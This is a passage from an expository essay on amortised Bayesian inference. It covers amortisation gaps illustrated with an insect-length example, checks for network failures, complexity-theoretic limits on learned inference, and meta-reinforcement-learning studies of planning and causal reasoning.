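On the harder images, sharing the mapping caused more error than restricting the form of the answer did. Cremer and colleagues found that this is partly because an autoencoder's model of the world adapts during training to have posteriors that bell curves fit well. A scientist's model can't adapt this way if it is fixed. A larger recognition network reduced the amortisation gap for clothing from 4.22 to 3.09, but larger networks also overfitted, and one did worse on new images than a smaller network with a more flexible form of answer.

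In these measurements, the amortisation gap is the whole difference between q and q*, including any part caused by faults in training. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, divide the error further into the part that would remain even with the best weights the network could have, the part that comes from training on a finite number of data sets, and the part that arises because the training algorithm does not find the best weights for those data sets.

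On problems where Hülskamp and colleagues could run long MCMC chains for comparison, the networks came very close to the exact predictions. The error from finite training data also fell about as theory predicts, roughly halving when the number of data sets doubled. But networks that differed only in their random starting points and training data still disagreed. In one design, two networks chose different categories for 9.1% of cases, and much more training data lowered this only to 7.6%. Hülskamp and colleagues trace the remaining error to a small share of inputs, plausibly ones that are rare in training. A rare input contributes little to the average score, so training does little to reduce the error on it.

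### One weight for every sample size

The insect task shows how a shared mapping produces errors, and how their direction depends on the training. Suppose a learner has to estimate the species mean as

10 + w(x̄ − 10)

where x̄ is the average of the n lengths it has seen and w is a fixed number. The exact answer also has this form, but its weight is 9/(9 + 4/n), which is 0.69 for one insect and 0.87 for three. The learner must use the same w for both.

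To find the best w, note that x̄ varies around the species mean with variance 4/n, and that species means vary around 10 with variance 9. The learner's average squared error is therefore

4w² E[1/n] + 9(1 − w)²

where E[1/n] is the average of 1/n over the training cases. Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives

w = 9 / (9 + 4E[1/n])

If 90% of the training cases have one insect and 10% have three, E[1/n] is 0.933 and w is about 0.71. With the proportions reversed, E[1/n] is 0.4 and w is about 0.85.

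| Learner | Estimate from one insect of 16 cm | Estimate from insects of 16, 12 and 15 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 14.15 | 13.77 |
| Trained on 90% one-insect cases (w = 0.71) | 14.24 | 13.06 |
| Trained on 90% three-insect cases (w = 0.85) | 15.09 | 13.68 |

A learner is nearly right on the number of insects it has seen most often. If it usually saw one, it underreacts to three, and if it usually saw three, it overreacts to one. The rare cases are no harder to compute, and more practice wouldn't remove the errors, because even a million more species would only bring w closer to the same compromise value. If people rely on such mappings, their errors should also depend on which questions they usually meet.

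A learner free to choose w for each question would get every answer right, so the whole error here is an amortisation gap and none of it comes from the restricted form. For the three insects, the gap is about 0.22 natural-log units, assuming the learner reports the correct standard deviation. An average score would hardly reveal this gap, because the learner's squared error is 24% above the minimum on the three-insect cases but only about 1% above it over the mix with mostly single insects.

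The solution is to let w depend on n. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) makes the general point that a network without some relevant information learns a compromise between several true posteriors, and that making the network bigger does not help. In a time-series example from *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023), a small network that received the current and previous observations could close the gap to separate optimisation, but a fairly large network that received only the current observation could not. The paper derives a condition for when a shared mapping can match separate optimisation, and proves that in some models no mapping can, however flexible it is and whatever data it receives.

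A network can also lose information it received. Neural processes are networks that imitate Gaussian processes, a standard Bayesian method for fitting curves. Many of them compress the data by averaging some features of each point, but the width of the exact posterior depends on products of features, which the averages do not preserve. In *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, Young (2026) shows in a simple case that the resulting amortisation gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of points, and that averaging the products as well makes it shrink in proportion to 1/n².

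Young also identifies an error that more data does not remove. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty depends on where the measurements are, not on their values, just as the biologist's standard deviation depends on the number of insects, not on their lengths. A network that mixes locations and values in one summary lets the values affect its uncertainty. Young recommends calculating the uncertainty from the locations alone.

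### Checks that a useless network can pass

*Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (2026) describes a network that scored extremely well while ignoring its inputs. All the training examples from one process had the same correct answer, so the network memorised it. The researchers discovered this with a five-minute test. They replaced the inputs with random noise or zeros, and the predictions did not change.

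An insect network that always predicted 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3.61 cm would also look well calibrated, because its 95% intervals would contain the next length 95% of the time across species drawn from the prior. The paper recommends checking whether the width of a network's predictions varies between data sets as it should.

Many designs use one network to summarise the data and another to turn the summary into a posterior, and either can be at fault when the answer is wrong. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) introduces a test that distinguishes poor summaries from poor inference. This can save someone from enlarging the second network when the problem is the summary.

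### Unfamiliar data

Suppose the biologist finds three insects from a remote island, all 40 cm long. The exact formula gives an estimated species mean of 36.1 cm. The biologist may decide that the prior is wrong for this island, but 36.1 cm follows from the stated assumptions. A trained network might return a very different estimate, because its training included almost no species of this size and so did little to correct bad answers there.

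Kühmichel and colleagues draw the same contrast between MCMC and amortised inference. When real data are unlike any of the simulated data, a network's answer can differ from the posterior of its own model and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. The networks in *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* also typically work only when the number of groups in a data set is within the range used in training.

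Pal and Jagannathan tested one of their networks outside its training range. It had trained on rotation values between −500 and 500, and they gave it simulated data with a value of −900. It returned a mean of −212 with a standard deviation of 202, about fifty times the usual width. They consider such unusual width a useful warning, though not a calibrated test.

In their other, less reassuring example, the training range for a quantity that measures scrambling of the signal ended at 200, and the true value was 400. The network returned 135.5 with a standard deviation of 37.2, which was wider than usual but still left the true value seven standard deviations away. Pal and Jagannathan conclude that the network does not extrapolate "with false confidence", which seems generous for this case. A sampler with the same prior could not have returned 400 either, since the prior excludes it, but the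 network's answer does not make clear that the true value lies beyond the limit.

Several methods try to detect unfamiliar data directly. The BayesFlow library compares a network's summary of the real data with its summaries of simulated data, and an unusual summary suggests that the answer is unreliable. This check works only if the summary preserves what is unusual about the data. In the insect task, the ideal summary contains the number of insects and the sum of their lengths. Three insects of 2, 14 and 27 cm have the same summary as the original three of 16, 12 and 15 cm, so they look ordinary, although lengths within one species should almost never differ that much.

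The test in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) should in principle catch such cases. It predicts the data from the summary, then measures how far the actual data depart from that prediction. The user chooses a false-alarm rate, say 5%, and the threshold is set at the departure that 5% of held-out simulations exceed. The test misses contamination too mild to exceed the threshold, and the method then leaves the distorted summary uncorrected.

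Disagreement between independently trained networks is another warning sign, and researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer. Hülskamp and colleagues found more disagreement on data sets unlike any that the networks' training could generate. But networks can agree and all be wrong, because they share a training distribution and design.

Training can also make a network more robust. By Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, equals p(x) whatever the value of μ. A network's posterior for the insects should therefore give the same ratio at μ = 13 as at μ = 14, and training can penalise any difference. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) applies this penalty to choosing between models. Computing the penalty doesn't require the correct answers, so a network can train on real data as well as simulations.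 Further computation at run time can also repair some errors.

### Changing the model

The biologist now learns that lengths within a species vary with a standard deviation of 3 cm instead of 2. This changes one number in the formula, and the estimate for the original three insects drops from 13.77 to 13.25 cm. Someone using MCMC would edit one line and run the chain again. A network trained with the old value has to be retrained unless the standard deviation was one of its inputs.

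Retraining raises the break-even point. If the biologist trains the ten-hour network from the earlier illustration, then revises the model ten times and retrains after each revision, training takes 110 hours in total and the break-even point rises from 600 questions to 6,600. Psychologists often face this problem because they try many versions of a model on the same few data sets. *Divide-and-Conquer* notes that training a separate network for each experimental design undermines the efficiency amortisation is supposed to bring.

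One response is to train a single network on many models and specify which one it should use. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, November 2026) introduced CogFormerV2, which does this for models of how people make decisions. These models describe a decision as evidence accumulating towards a threshold, and predict both the choice and the time it takes. CogFormerV2 covers three families, for choices between two options, choices between several options, and responses on a continuous scale such as an angle.

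The network receives the responses, the experimental conditions, a code for the family, and a grid of zeros and ones that specifies which conditions affect which parameters. A researcher can therefore revise a model by changing the grid's entries. The possible combinations give about 14.6 billion models. Training took 24.5 hours on one graphics processor and used 192 million simulated data sets, so it covered at most 1.3% of these models.

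Huang and colleagues estimate that training a separate network for every model would take 36.5 billion hours, which implies 2.5 hours per model. The rate per model is a fairer basis for comparison because nobody would want all the models. At that rate, CogFormerV2 saves time for anyone who needs more than about ten of them.

Its wider scope makes it somewhat less accurate than networks trained for one model each. The next table compares their errors, scaled to the range of each parameter.

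| Family | Single-model networks | CogFormerV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| Several options | 0.075 | 0.082 |
| Continuous scale | 0.043 | 0.049 |

CogFormerV2's errors are 9% to 17% larger than the single-model networks'. Each of the three differences is only about one standard error, but all are in the same direction. *CogFormer* (2026) tested an earlier version and similarly found errors within about 15% of the single-model networks'. It also found that more simulations reduced the remaining gap in how well the network captured relationships between parameters.

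Huang and colleagues also tried a fourth family, the linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence grows at a constant rate during each decision. Without further training, CogFormerV2 recovered some of the parameters, but its uncertainty estimates were inaccurate. Further training on 12.8 million simulations, under 7% of the original number, reduced the error on one test model from 0.228 to 0.171 without harming performance on the original families. But across a wider set of test models, its error was still 0.134, compared with 0.076 for single-model networks.

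The network's summaries may also limit which new models this approach can handle. Huang and colleagues note that a new model might depend on a feature of the data, such as the very slowest responses, that was irrelevant to every model in the original training. If the summary has discarded that feature, training a new network on the summary cannot recover it.

### Questions that nobody trained for

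Suppose the biologist discovers that insects shorter than 11 cm can escape through the mesh of the trap. An explicit model describes how the data were produced, so the biologist can add the escapes to it and recalculate the species mean. The model can also answer new questions, such as how many insects escaped. A network trained only to predict the next length has no input for information about the mesh and no output for the number of insects that escaped.

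Ong, Tan and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Programming Versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition*, argue that people constantly make such changes. They favour probabilistic programming, in which a program specifies how data arise and general-purpose algorithms reason backwards from the data. In their view, people not only adjust to past experience but also build theories of how the world works, revise and reorganise them, and reason with them. The usual kind of meta-learning does not capture this, because it happens "offline", before the new theory exists.

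Ong and colleagues also object to citing the slowness of exact inference as an argument for meta-learning, since psychologists have had considerable success with other approximations, including MCMC. But they suggest that people might use learned inference when a familiar model applies, and work out the answer when the model is new or has just changed.

Székely and Orbán (2024), in *Bayes beyond the predictive distribution*, focus more on what researchers can learn from a trained network. Binz and colleagues base their argument on the fact that a trained network and a Bayesian model can make the same predictions. Székely and Orbán reply that those predictions depend on the prior, and that it is unclear which prior a network has learned. Agreement is easy to establish with plenty of data, but it reveals little about the prior, which then hardly affects the predictions. The prior matters a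 great deal when data are scarce, but agreement is then hard to establish.

In the insect example, the prior matters less as the number of specimens grows. After one specimen of 16 cm, the exact estimate is 14.15 cm and an estimate that ignores the prior is 16 cm. After fifty specimens with the same average, the two estimates differ by about 0.05 cm. Székely and Orbán prefer models that state their priors and likelihoods, because researchers can then test rival assumptions that might stay hidden in a network.

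In *Meta-learning*, their reply to the commentaries, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) call the choice between the two approaches a "wrong dichotomy". A researcher can write down an explicit process that generates data, train a network on samples from it, and compare the result with networks trained on other assumptions. The process could be a distribution over probabilistic programs, so that the network learns to do inference for many programs. They add that researchers can collect training samples from people or the environment.

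This answers the worry about hidden assumptions well, at least when a researcher has written the simulator, because the assumptions are then as open to inspection as those of any Bayesian model. Researchers still need to check what the network has learned from them, since the agent in *Alchemy* did not learn the structure of its game through practice alone.

Training a network on a distribution over programs is a weaker answer to Ong and colleagues, because the network can handle only revisions that resemble those in the distribution, and somebody has to choose the distribution beforehand. CogFormerV2, a working example on a smaller scale, handles billions of revisions without retraining, but each one combines options that its designers had already thought of, and a new family of models required more training.

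People who hear about the hole in the trap will probably raise their estimate of the number of small insects straight away. They may be applying a general method learned from many other cases of missing evidence, or they may be working out the consequences on the spot. The commentaries and the reply offer no experiment that would separate these explanations.

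## Whether training can make an intractable problem tractable

The break-even calculation assumes that training can produce a network that gives good answers. Binz and colleagues go further in their first argument for meta-learning, claiming that it can come close to optimal learning even where exact Bayesian inference is intractable. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, limits how far this can be true.

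### What NP-hardness means

Suppose a host is drawing up a guest list, and several friends make three-part demands, such as "invite Ana, or leave out Ben, or invite Cleo". A list satisfies a demand if it meets at least one part. Checking whether a finished list satisfies everybody is quick, but finding such a list may be slow, because n possible guests make 2ⁿ possible lists.

Computer scientists call this puzzle 3-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes 3-SAT as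 the prototype of the hardest problems in NP. A computer can quickly translate any other NP problem into 3-SAT, so a fast method for 3-SAT would solve them all. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would have the same consequence. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists (that is, P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

Beliefs of this kind can be wrong. Many hardness results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Those hardness results have therefore lost their premise, but the refutation doesn't help anyone solve actual problems. OpenAI's algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it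 amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Exact and approximate inference

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows between variables, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. The QMR-DT network of diseases and symptoms is an example.

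The proof turns a puzzle like the host's into a network. Each guest becomes a variable that is true or false with equal probability. Each demand becomes a variable that is true if the guests' values meet it, and a last variable is true if they meet all the demands. The probability that the last variable is true equals the number of acceptable lists divided by 2ⁿ. With three guests and only the demand about Ana, Ben and Cleo, it is 7/8. Anyone who can compute this probability exactly can tell whether it is above zero, and so whether the puzzle has a solution.

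The host can easily get a rough answer to the same question by tossing the coins 10,000 times and counting how often the resulting list is acceptable. This usually gives the probability to within 0.01. But if there are 60 guests and only one acceptable list, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the host will almost certainly count zero, just as if no list were acceptable.

Most inference starts from evidence, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even a rough answer is then hard to guarantee. Suppose a fast method could always estimate a probability, given some evidence, with an error below a fixed margin smaller than 0.5. The host tells the method, as evidence, that the list meets all the demands, and asks how probable it is that Ana is on it. If every acceptable list includes Ana, the true answer is 1, so the estimate is above 0.5 and the host invites her. If no acceptable list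 includes her, the estimate is below 0.5 and the host leaves her out. If some do and some don't, either choice is safe. The host adds the choice to the evidence and asks about Ben. After n questions the host has a complete list, and if it fails the final check, the puzzle has no solution. So a fast method that guaranteed even this much accuracy would solve 3-SAT quickly.

### Tables and circuits

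Storing every answer in advance soon becomes impossible as the number of observations grows. Thirty yes-or-no observations have 2³⁰ possible combinations, so a table of answers would need about 1.07 billion entries. A learner who met a new combination every second would take 34 years to fill it, and each extra observation doubles the table's size. If observations can also be missing, as some of a patient's test results usually are, thirty of them have about 206 trillion combinations.

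A learned mapping is useful only if it is much smaller than the table. A wide enough network is guaranteed to be able to represent the right function, but the guarantee doesn't limit how wide the network must be. For thirty yes-or-no observations, a network with one hidden unit for each combination would be wide enough, but it would need about a billion units, as many as the table has entries.

If a problem is NP-hard, a small network trained in polynomial time presumably cannot do the same job, because training the network and then running it would together solve the problem in polynomial time. But amortised inference allows training to take very long, so a fairer test puts no limit on training and requires only that the finished network be small.

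A network with fixed weights, stored to a fixed precision, is equivalent to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates whose size grows only polynomially with the number of weights. Even unlimited training can only pick the best circuit of that size. In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published a proof that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if polynomial-size circuits could solve an NP-hard problem on every input.

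The hierarchy sorts problems by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". Asking whether there is an acceptable guest list is on the first level. The second level includes asking whether there is a list that stays acceptable for every pair of guests who might cancel, when the demands and possible cancellations are given in a compact form. Each extra alternation seems to add difficulty, much as looking another move ahead does in chess. A collapse would mean that every problem in the hierarchy could be stated with only two alternating parts.

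The proof uses the host's trick of settling one guest at a time, which lets a circuit for 3-SAT find solutions as well as answer yes or no. The question "for every x, is there a y that fits it?" then becomes "is there a small circuit that finds a fitting y for every x?", which puts "there is" before "for every". In longer questions that alternate between the two, this swap places parts of the same kind next to each other so that they merge, and repeating it leaves only two parts.

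Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy does not collapse, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and also unproved. If they are right, no amount of training can produce small networks that answer every question correctly for an NP-hard inference problem. The same holds for the rough answers Dagum and Luby considered. But the theorem is about how network size grows as problems get larger. It does not establish how large a network must be for thirty observations, or how many questions a smaller one would get wrong.

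In November 2026 Anthropic proved a related limit without relying on any unproved assumption. Circuits that only add and multiply must be larger than any polynomial in n to compute the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. The permanent appears in ordinary inference. Suppose the biologist has ten insects, one from each of ten known species, and the labels have fallen off. The probability of the measured lengths is an average over all 3,628,800 ways of matching insects to species, and the sum in that average is the permanent of a 10 × 10 table of likelihoods. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI released its own proof on the same day, with a slightly weaker bound. Both bounds are well below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes.

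This result does not carry over to trained networks, which also compare numbers and switch units on and off. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that circuits limited to adding and multiplying could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that P versus NP remains open. The permanent is also hard only when the answer must be exact, at least for tables without negative numbers, such as tables of likelihoods. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a fast randomised approximation for these in 2001.

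### Which problems become easy after offline work

Researchers in knowledge compilation also study how to do work in advance so that later questions can be answered faster, but without any learning. They divide a problem into a part that stays fixed, such as a store of medical knowledge, and a part that changes with each question, such as a patient's symptoms. A program translates the fixed part into a more convenient form, however long that takes. In 2002, Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis compared such forms by how compact they are and which questions a program can answer quickly with them. Forms that allow quick answers to more kinds of questions tend to be less compact. For instance, some forms let a program count all the solutions to a puzzle in time proportional to the size of the compiled form, but that form may be exponentially larger than the original.

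Marco Cadoli and colleagues classified problems by whether this kind of preprocessing can help. It clearly helps when there are few possible questions. If every question asks whether the stored knowledge implies that one of n facts is true, or that it is false, there are 2n questions, and a table can hold all the answers. A doctor who uses exactly two of QMR-DT's roughly 4,000 findings at a time could face about 32 million combinations of results, which a computer can manage. With three findings, there are about 85 billion.

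Preprocessing doesn't help in general when a question is long enough to contain a hard problem of its own. For thirty guests, there are 32,480 possible demands that name three different people. A single network could contain all of them, each with a switch. To pose a particular puzzle, someone turns on the switches for its demands and takes as evidence that the guest list meets them. Every puzzle about thirty guests is therefore a question about the same unchanging network, and the same construction works for any number of guests. If a small compiled form could answer all such questions, small circuits could solve 3-SAT and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. A person could therefore study one fixed network for a lifetime and still find some questions about it intractable.

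Restricting the structure of the network is more promising. Treewidth measures roughly how far the diagram is from a tree, in which only one path connects any two variables. For n yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of w, exact inference takes on the order of n × 2ʷ⁺¹ steps. With 100 variables and a treewidth of 3, that is about 1,600 steps, even though the variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that the number of values each variable can take must also be limited. Under these restrictions inference is tractable without training, although training may still save time.

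In 2010 Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued that low treewidth is also necessary for any general method to be fast on a network. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it no longer holds now that the hypothesis has failed. Fortnow notes that this failure does not make the hypothesis's consequences false, so their conclusion may still be correct.

### The objection to Bayesian models of the mind

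Cognitive scientists have used these results to criticise Bayesian psychology. They start from what *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis, which is that people can have only abilities that can be carried out in a realistic time with limited resources. Many Bayesian psychologists accept that exact inference would take too long with such resources, and reply that the mind approximates it.

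Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argue that approximation alone does not guarantee tractability. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which means choosing true or false for every hypothesis so that the whole combination is as probable as possible given some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard to find a combination with a probability of at least q, for every fixed q between 0 and 1.

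These theorems assume that the network can be any network and that the method must succeed on every input. They are evidence of intractability only if P ≠ NP. Kwisthout and colleagues acknowledge that sampling programs often run fast and perform well. They explain that the programs succeed on a restricted set of inputs, while the psychologists' models are stated for all inputs. They want psychologists to keep using Bayesian models and to say which restriction makes each one tractable.

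NP-hardness is a property of the relation between questions and answers, so it applies to any method that always gives the right answers, including a trained network, even if the network doesn't apply Bayes' rule step by step. It therefore still applies if people only behave as if they were doing Bayesian calculations, a defence that van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examine in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. NP-hardness also doesn't favour any rival explanation of human speed, because someone who draws a few samples or uses a rule of thumb faces the same limits.

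### A theorem about learning from people

The circuit argument allows unlimited training, whereas a theorem from 2024 concerns whether a learner can find a good program in reasonable time, even if a small one exists. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, conclude from it that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

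In this set-up, an engineer can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that behaves appropriately more often than chance. If 4 of 100 possible behaviours suit a situation, chance is 4%. The program's margin over chance can shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. The engineer needs to find such a program only some of the time. Because this standard is very low, a proof that nobody can meet it looks stronger.

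The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Given example inputs labelled yes or no, the task is to tell which of two promised cases holds. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If the engineer had a fast learning method that worked on any source of examples, they could solve this problem by running the method on the labelled examples and checking whether the resulting program beats chance. So no such method exists, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms.

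In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the words "any source of examples". The informal version of the problem is about human behaviour, but the proof needs a learner that works for every distribution a computer can sample from quickly. Human behaviour is one distribution, or at most a narrow family of them, and it is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of the game. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on Hirahara's problem.

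Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would imply that tasks machines can already learn are intractable. The proof doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour, so it would apply equally to labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. It would even apply to pictures sorted by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivial to learn.

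One could try to rescue the theorem by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling functions used in cryptography, whose outputs nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small, so people use pen and paper for long calculations. The learning problem may become much easier if the examples include these written steps, and removing them makes the problem harder but no longer a natural test of whether human behaviour can be learned. A repaired proof would also have to account for learners that start with suitable assumptions, as image networks do by treating nearby pixels together.

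Guerzhoy's central objection is correct. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known in some form since the 1980s. It does not settle whether a fast method can learn human behaviour, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that one can.

### What a defender has to show

Defenders of amortised inference can reply to all of these results that the theorems concern the worst case, while a person needs to do well only on the questions they actually face. Kwisthout (2015) observes that an approximation algorithm, in the usual sense, guarantees an answer whose value is within some bound of the best. Nobody expects such guarantees from people. Restricting the questions can also make a problem much easier. If every demand in the party puzzle has two parts instead of three, a fast method solves all the puzzles.

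Experience with computers supports this reply up to a point. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still need P = NP. Codes are different because cryptographers design them to be hard to break in typical cases, not just the worst ones, and practice on millions of encrypted messages should not help anyone read the next one. Focusing on typical questions therefore makes a problem easier only if those questions have some structure that a method can use.

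A defender has to identify this structure and give evidence that the problems people solve have it. If the structure is low treewidth, the defender would have to find out which causal connections people use in some domain and measure the treewidth of the network they form. Kwisthout and colleagues accept psychological or ecological reasons for such a restriction, but the restriction has to be stated.

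The defender must then show that a learner can exploit the structure after a realistic amount of practice. The agent in *Alchemy* failed to do so in a billion episodes.

Assuming too much structure also limits what the proposal can explain. If people can amortise only because their questions are few and similar, the proposal explains their speed on familiar questions but not their reasoning about new ones. The restriction has to be broad enough to cover new questions and strict enough to keep them tractable. Low treewidth might meet both requirements, because a network with low treewidth can have thousands of variables and an enormous number of possible questions and still allow fast exact inference. Psychologists could also test this idea, since it predicts that people should get slower or less accurate as the connections in a problem become more tangled, even when the number of variables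 stays the same.

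## Planning: how training can replace search in AI systems

The obvious way to plan is to search, which means listing the actions available now, the situations that could follow, the actions available in each of those, and so on until the outcomes are clear enough to compare. The computation required multiplies with every step. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 900 possible sequences for the next two moves (one by each side), 729 million for the next six and 590 trillion for the next ten.

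Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, examining every line of play takes about four seconds for six moves ahead, 55 minutes for eight and 34 days for ten. Deep Blue saved time by pruning: once a program has found a good move, it can reject another move as soon as it finds a reply that makes it worse than the first, without examining the other replies. At best, pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same effort, but the number of positions to examine still grows exponentially with each move. Deep Blue therefore had to stop searching before the end of most games and score the positions it had reached, using thousands of features that its engineers had chosen beforehand.

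A policy, which maps situations to actions, avoids the search altogether. Applying it takes the same time whether an action's benefit comes one move later or twenty. It plays the same role in planning as the formula for the species mean did in the insect problem. Getting a good policy is difficult.

### The two-step task

Unlike a model-based learner, a model-free learner has no model of what leads to what and tends to repeat whatever has been rewarded. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published the two-step task, which was designed to distinguish the two kinds of learner from a player's choices alone and has become a standard test for people. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave a version of it to a neural network in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016).

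We can picture their version as two buttons and two rooms. The left button leads to the red room 75% of the time and to the blue room otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other only 10% of the time, but the player doesn't know which room gives the reward more often.

Suppose the player presses the right button, lands in the red room against the odds, and gets a reward. A model-free player presses right again, because pressing right just led to a reward. A model-based player switches to left. The reward makes it 90% likely that red is the good room, and left usually leads there, so pressing left gives a 66% chance of a reward and pressing right only 34%.

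| Last round | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Unusual room, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Usual room, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual room, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

Wang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on episodes of ten rounds, and chose the good room at random for each episode. The training algorithm was model-free, meaning that it made rewarded choices more likely and had no representation of where the buttons lead. After training, they counted how often the network repeated its last choice, and found a model-based pattern. When they removed the reward from the network's input, the network performed at chance.

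A much simpler mechanism than planning would produce the same pattern of choices as the network's. A player could press left after a reward in the red room or a failure in the blue one, and right after a reward in the blue room or a failure in the red one. This player's choices would match the right-hand column of the table in every row, though the player never thinks about where a button leads. Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a model-free system with a suitable description of its situation can look model-based in this task, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their network worked this way.

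Such rules work because the 75% and 25% probabilities stayed the same in every episode. If someone swapped the buttons' wiring and announced it, a planner would adapt immediately, while the rules would keep sending the player to the wrong room. But as long as the wiring stays the same, the network gets the benefit of planning without having to plan at run time.

Another of their experiments required the network to give up reward now to get more later. It faced eleven slot machines and had five plays. One machine always paid 5, nine always paid 1, and the eleventh paid 1 or less, but the amount revealed which machine paid 5. A random pick from the other ten pays 1.4 on average, and the eleventh pays 0.55. The trained network played the eleventh machine once and then collected 5 on each of the remaining four plays. Two standard algorithms for slot-machine problems did not use the clue.

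### Cause and effect

Planning depends on knowing what an action will cause, which is harder to learn than which things tend to occur together. For example, people who exercise may have healthier hearts only because they are younger. Getting people of all ages to exercise would show whether exercise itself helps, since age would no longer determine who exercises. A counterfactual question goes further and concerns a single past case, such as whether a patient who died of a heart attack would have lived with more exercise.

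In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks that require all three kinds of reasoning. Every episode used a system of five variables, one of them hidden. Each variable was the sum of its causes, each added or subtracted, plus a little random noise. The network had four steps to gather information before a final test. In the test, the program forced one visible variable to −5 and identified it to the network, which then picked a visible variable and received its value as points. Picking at random scores −1.25 on average, and avoiding the forced variable scores about 0. Scoring higher requires using the causal relationships between the variables.

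The networks were trained with model-free reinforcement learning and tested on 408 systems. None of these had appeared in training, even under different labels, so the networks could not solve them by recalling stored answers.

One network could only observe, though it could select cases in which a chosen variable happened to equal 5. Dasgupta and colleagues compared it with a calculation that used the exact correlations but treated a forced value like an observed one. If A causes B, then a very low B suggests that A is low too, but forcing B down reveals nothing about A. The network scored significantly higher than the calculation, but only when the forced variable had a cause, which is the only case in which the difference between forcing and observing matters.

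A second network could set variables itself. Overall, it scored only marginally higher than the observing network, but it scored clearly higher when the forced variable shared a hidden cause with another variable, a case that observation alone generally cannot resolve.

A third network had to answer counterfactual questions by picking the variable that would have been highest in the previous step if the program had forced a different variable. The noise from that step carried over, so a network could do better by inferring that noise. This network scored higher than the second one only where several variables had the same expected value and the noise determined which was highest.

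In all three settings, networks that chose their own tests beat networks that received random ones. Dasgupta and colleagues did not program in any rules of causal inference, and each network's advantage appeared exactly where the theory predicts. This is good evidence that training produced a general method for this family of systems, though the family is narrow, with five variables, simple sums and only 59,049 possible wirings. The experiments also measured points rather than speed. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery* (2022) describes a later system that uses the same approach to estimate the wiring itself and takes milliseconds.

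### Chess with and without search

Chess is a better test of how far training can replace search, because search is known to improve play and ratings measure how much weaker a player is without it.

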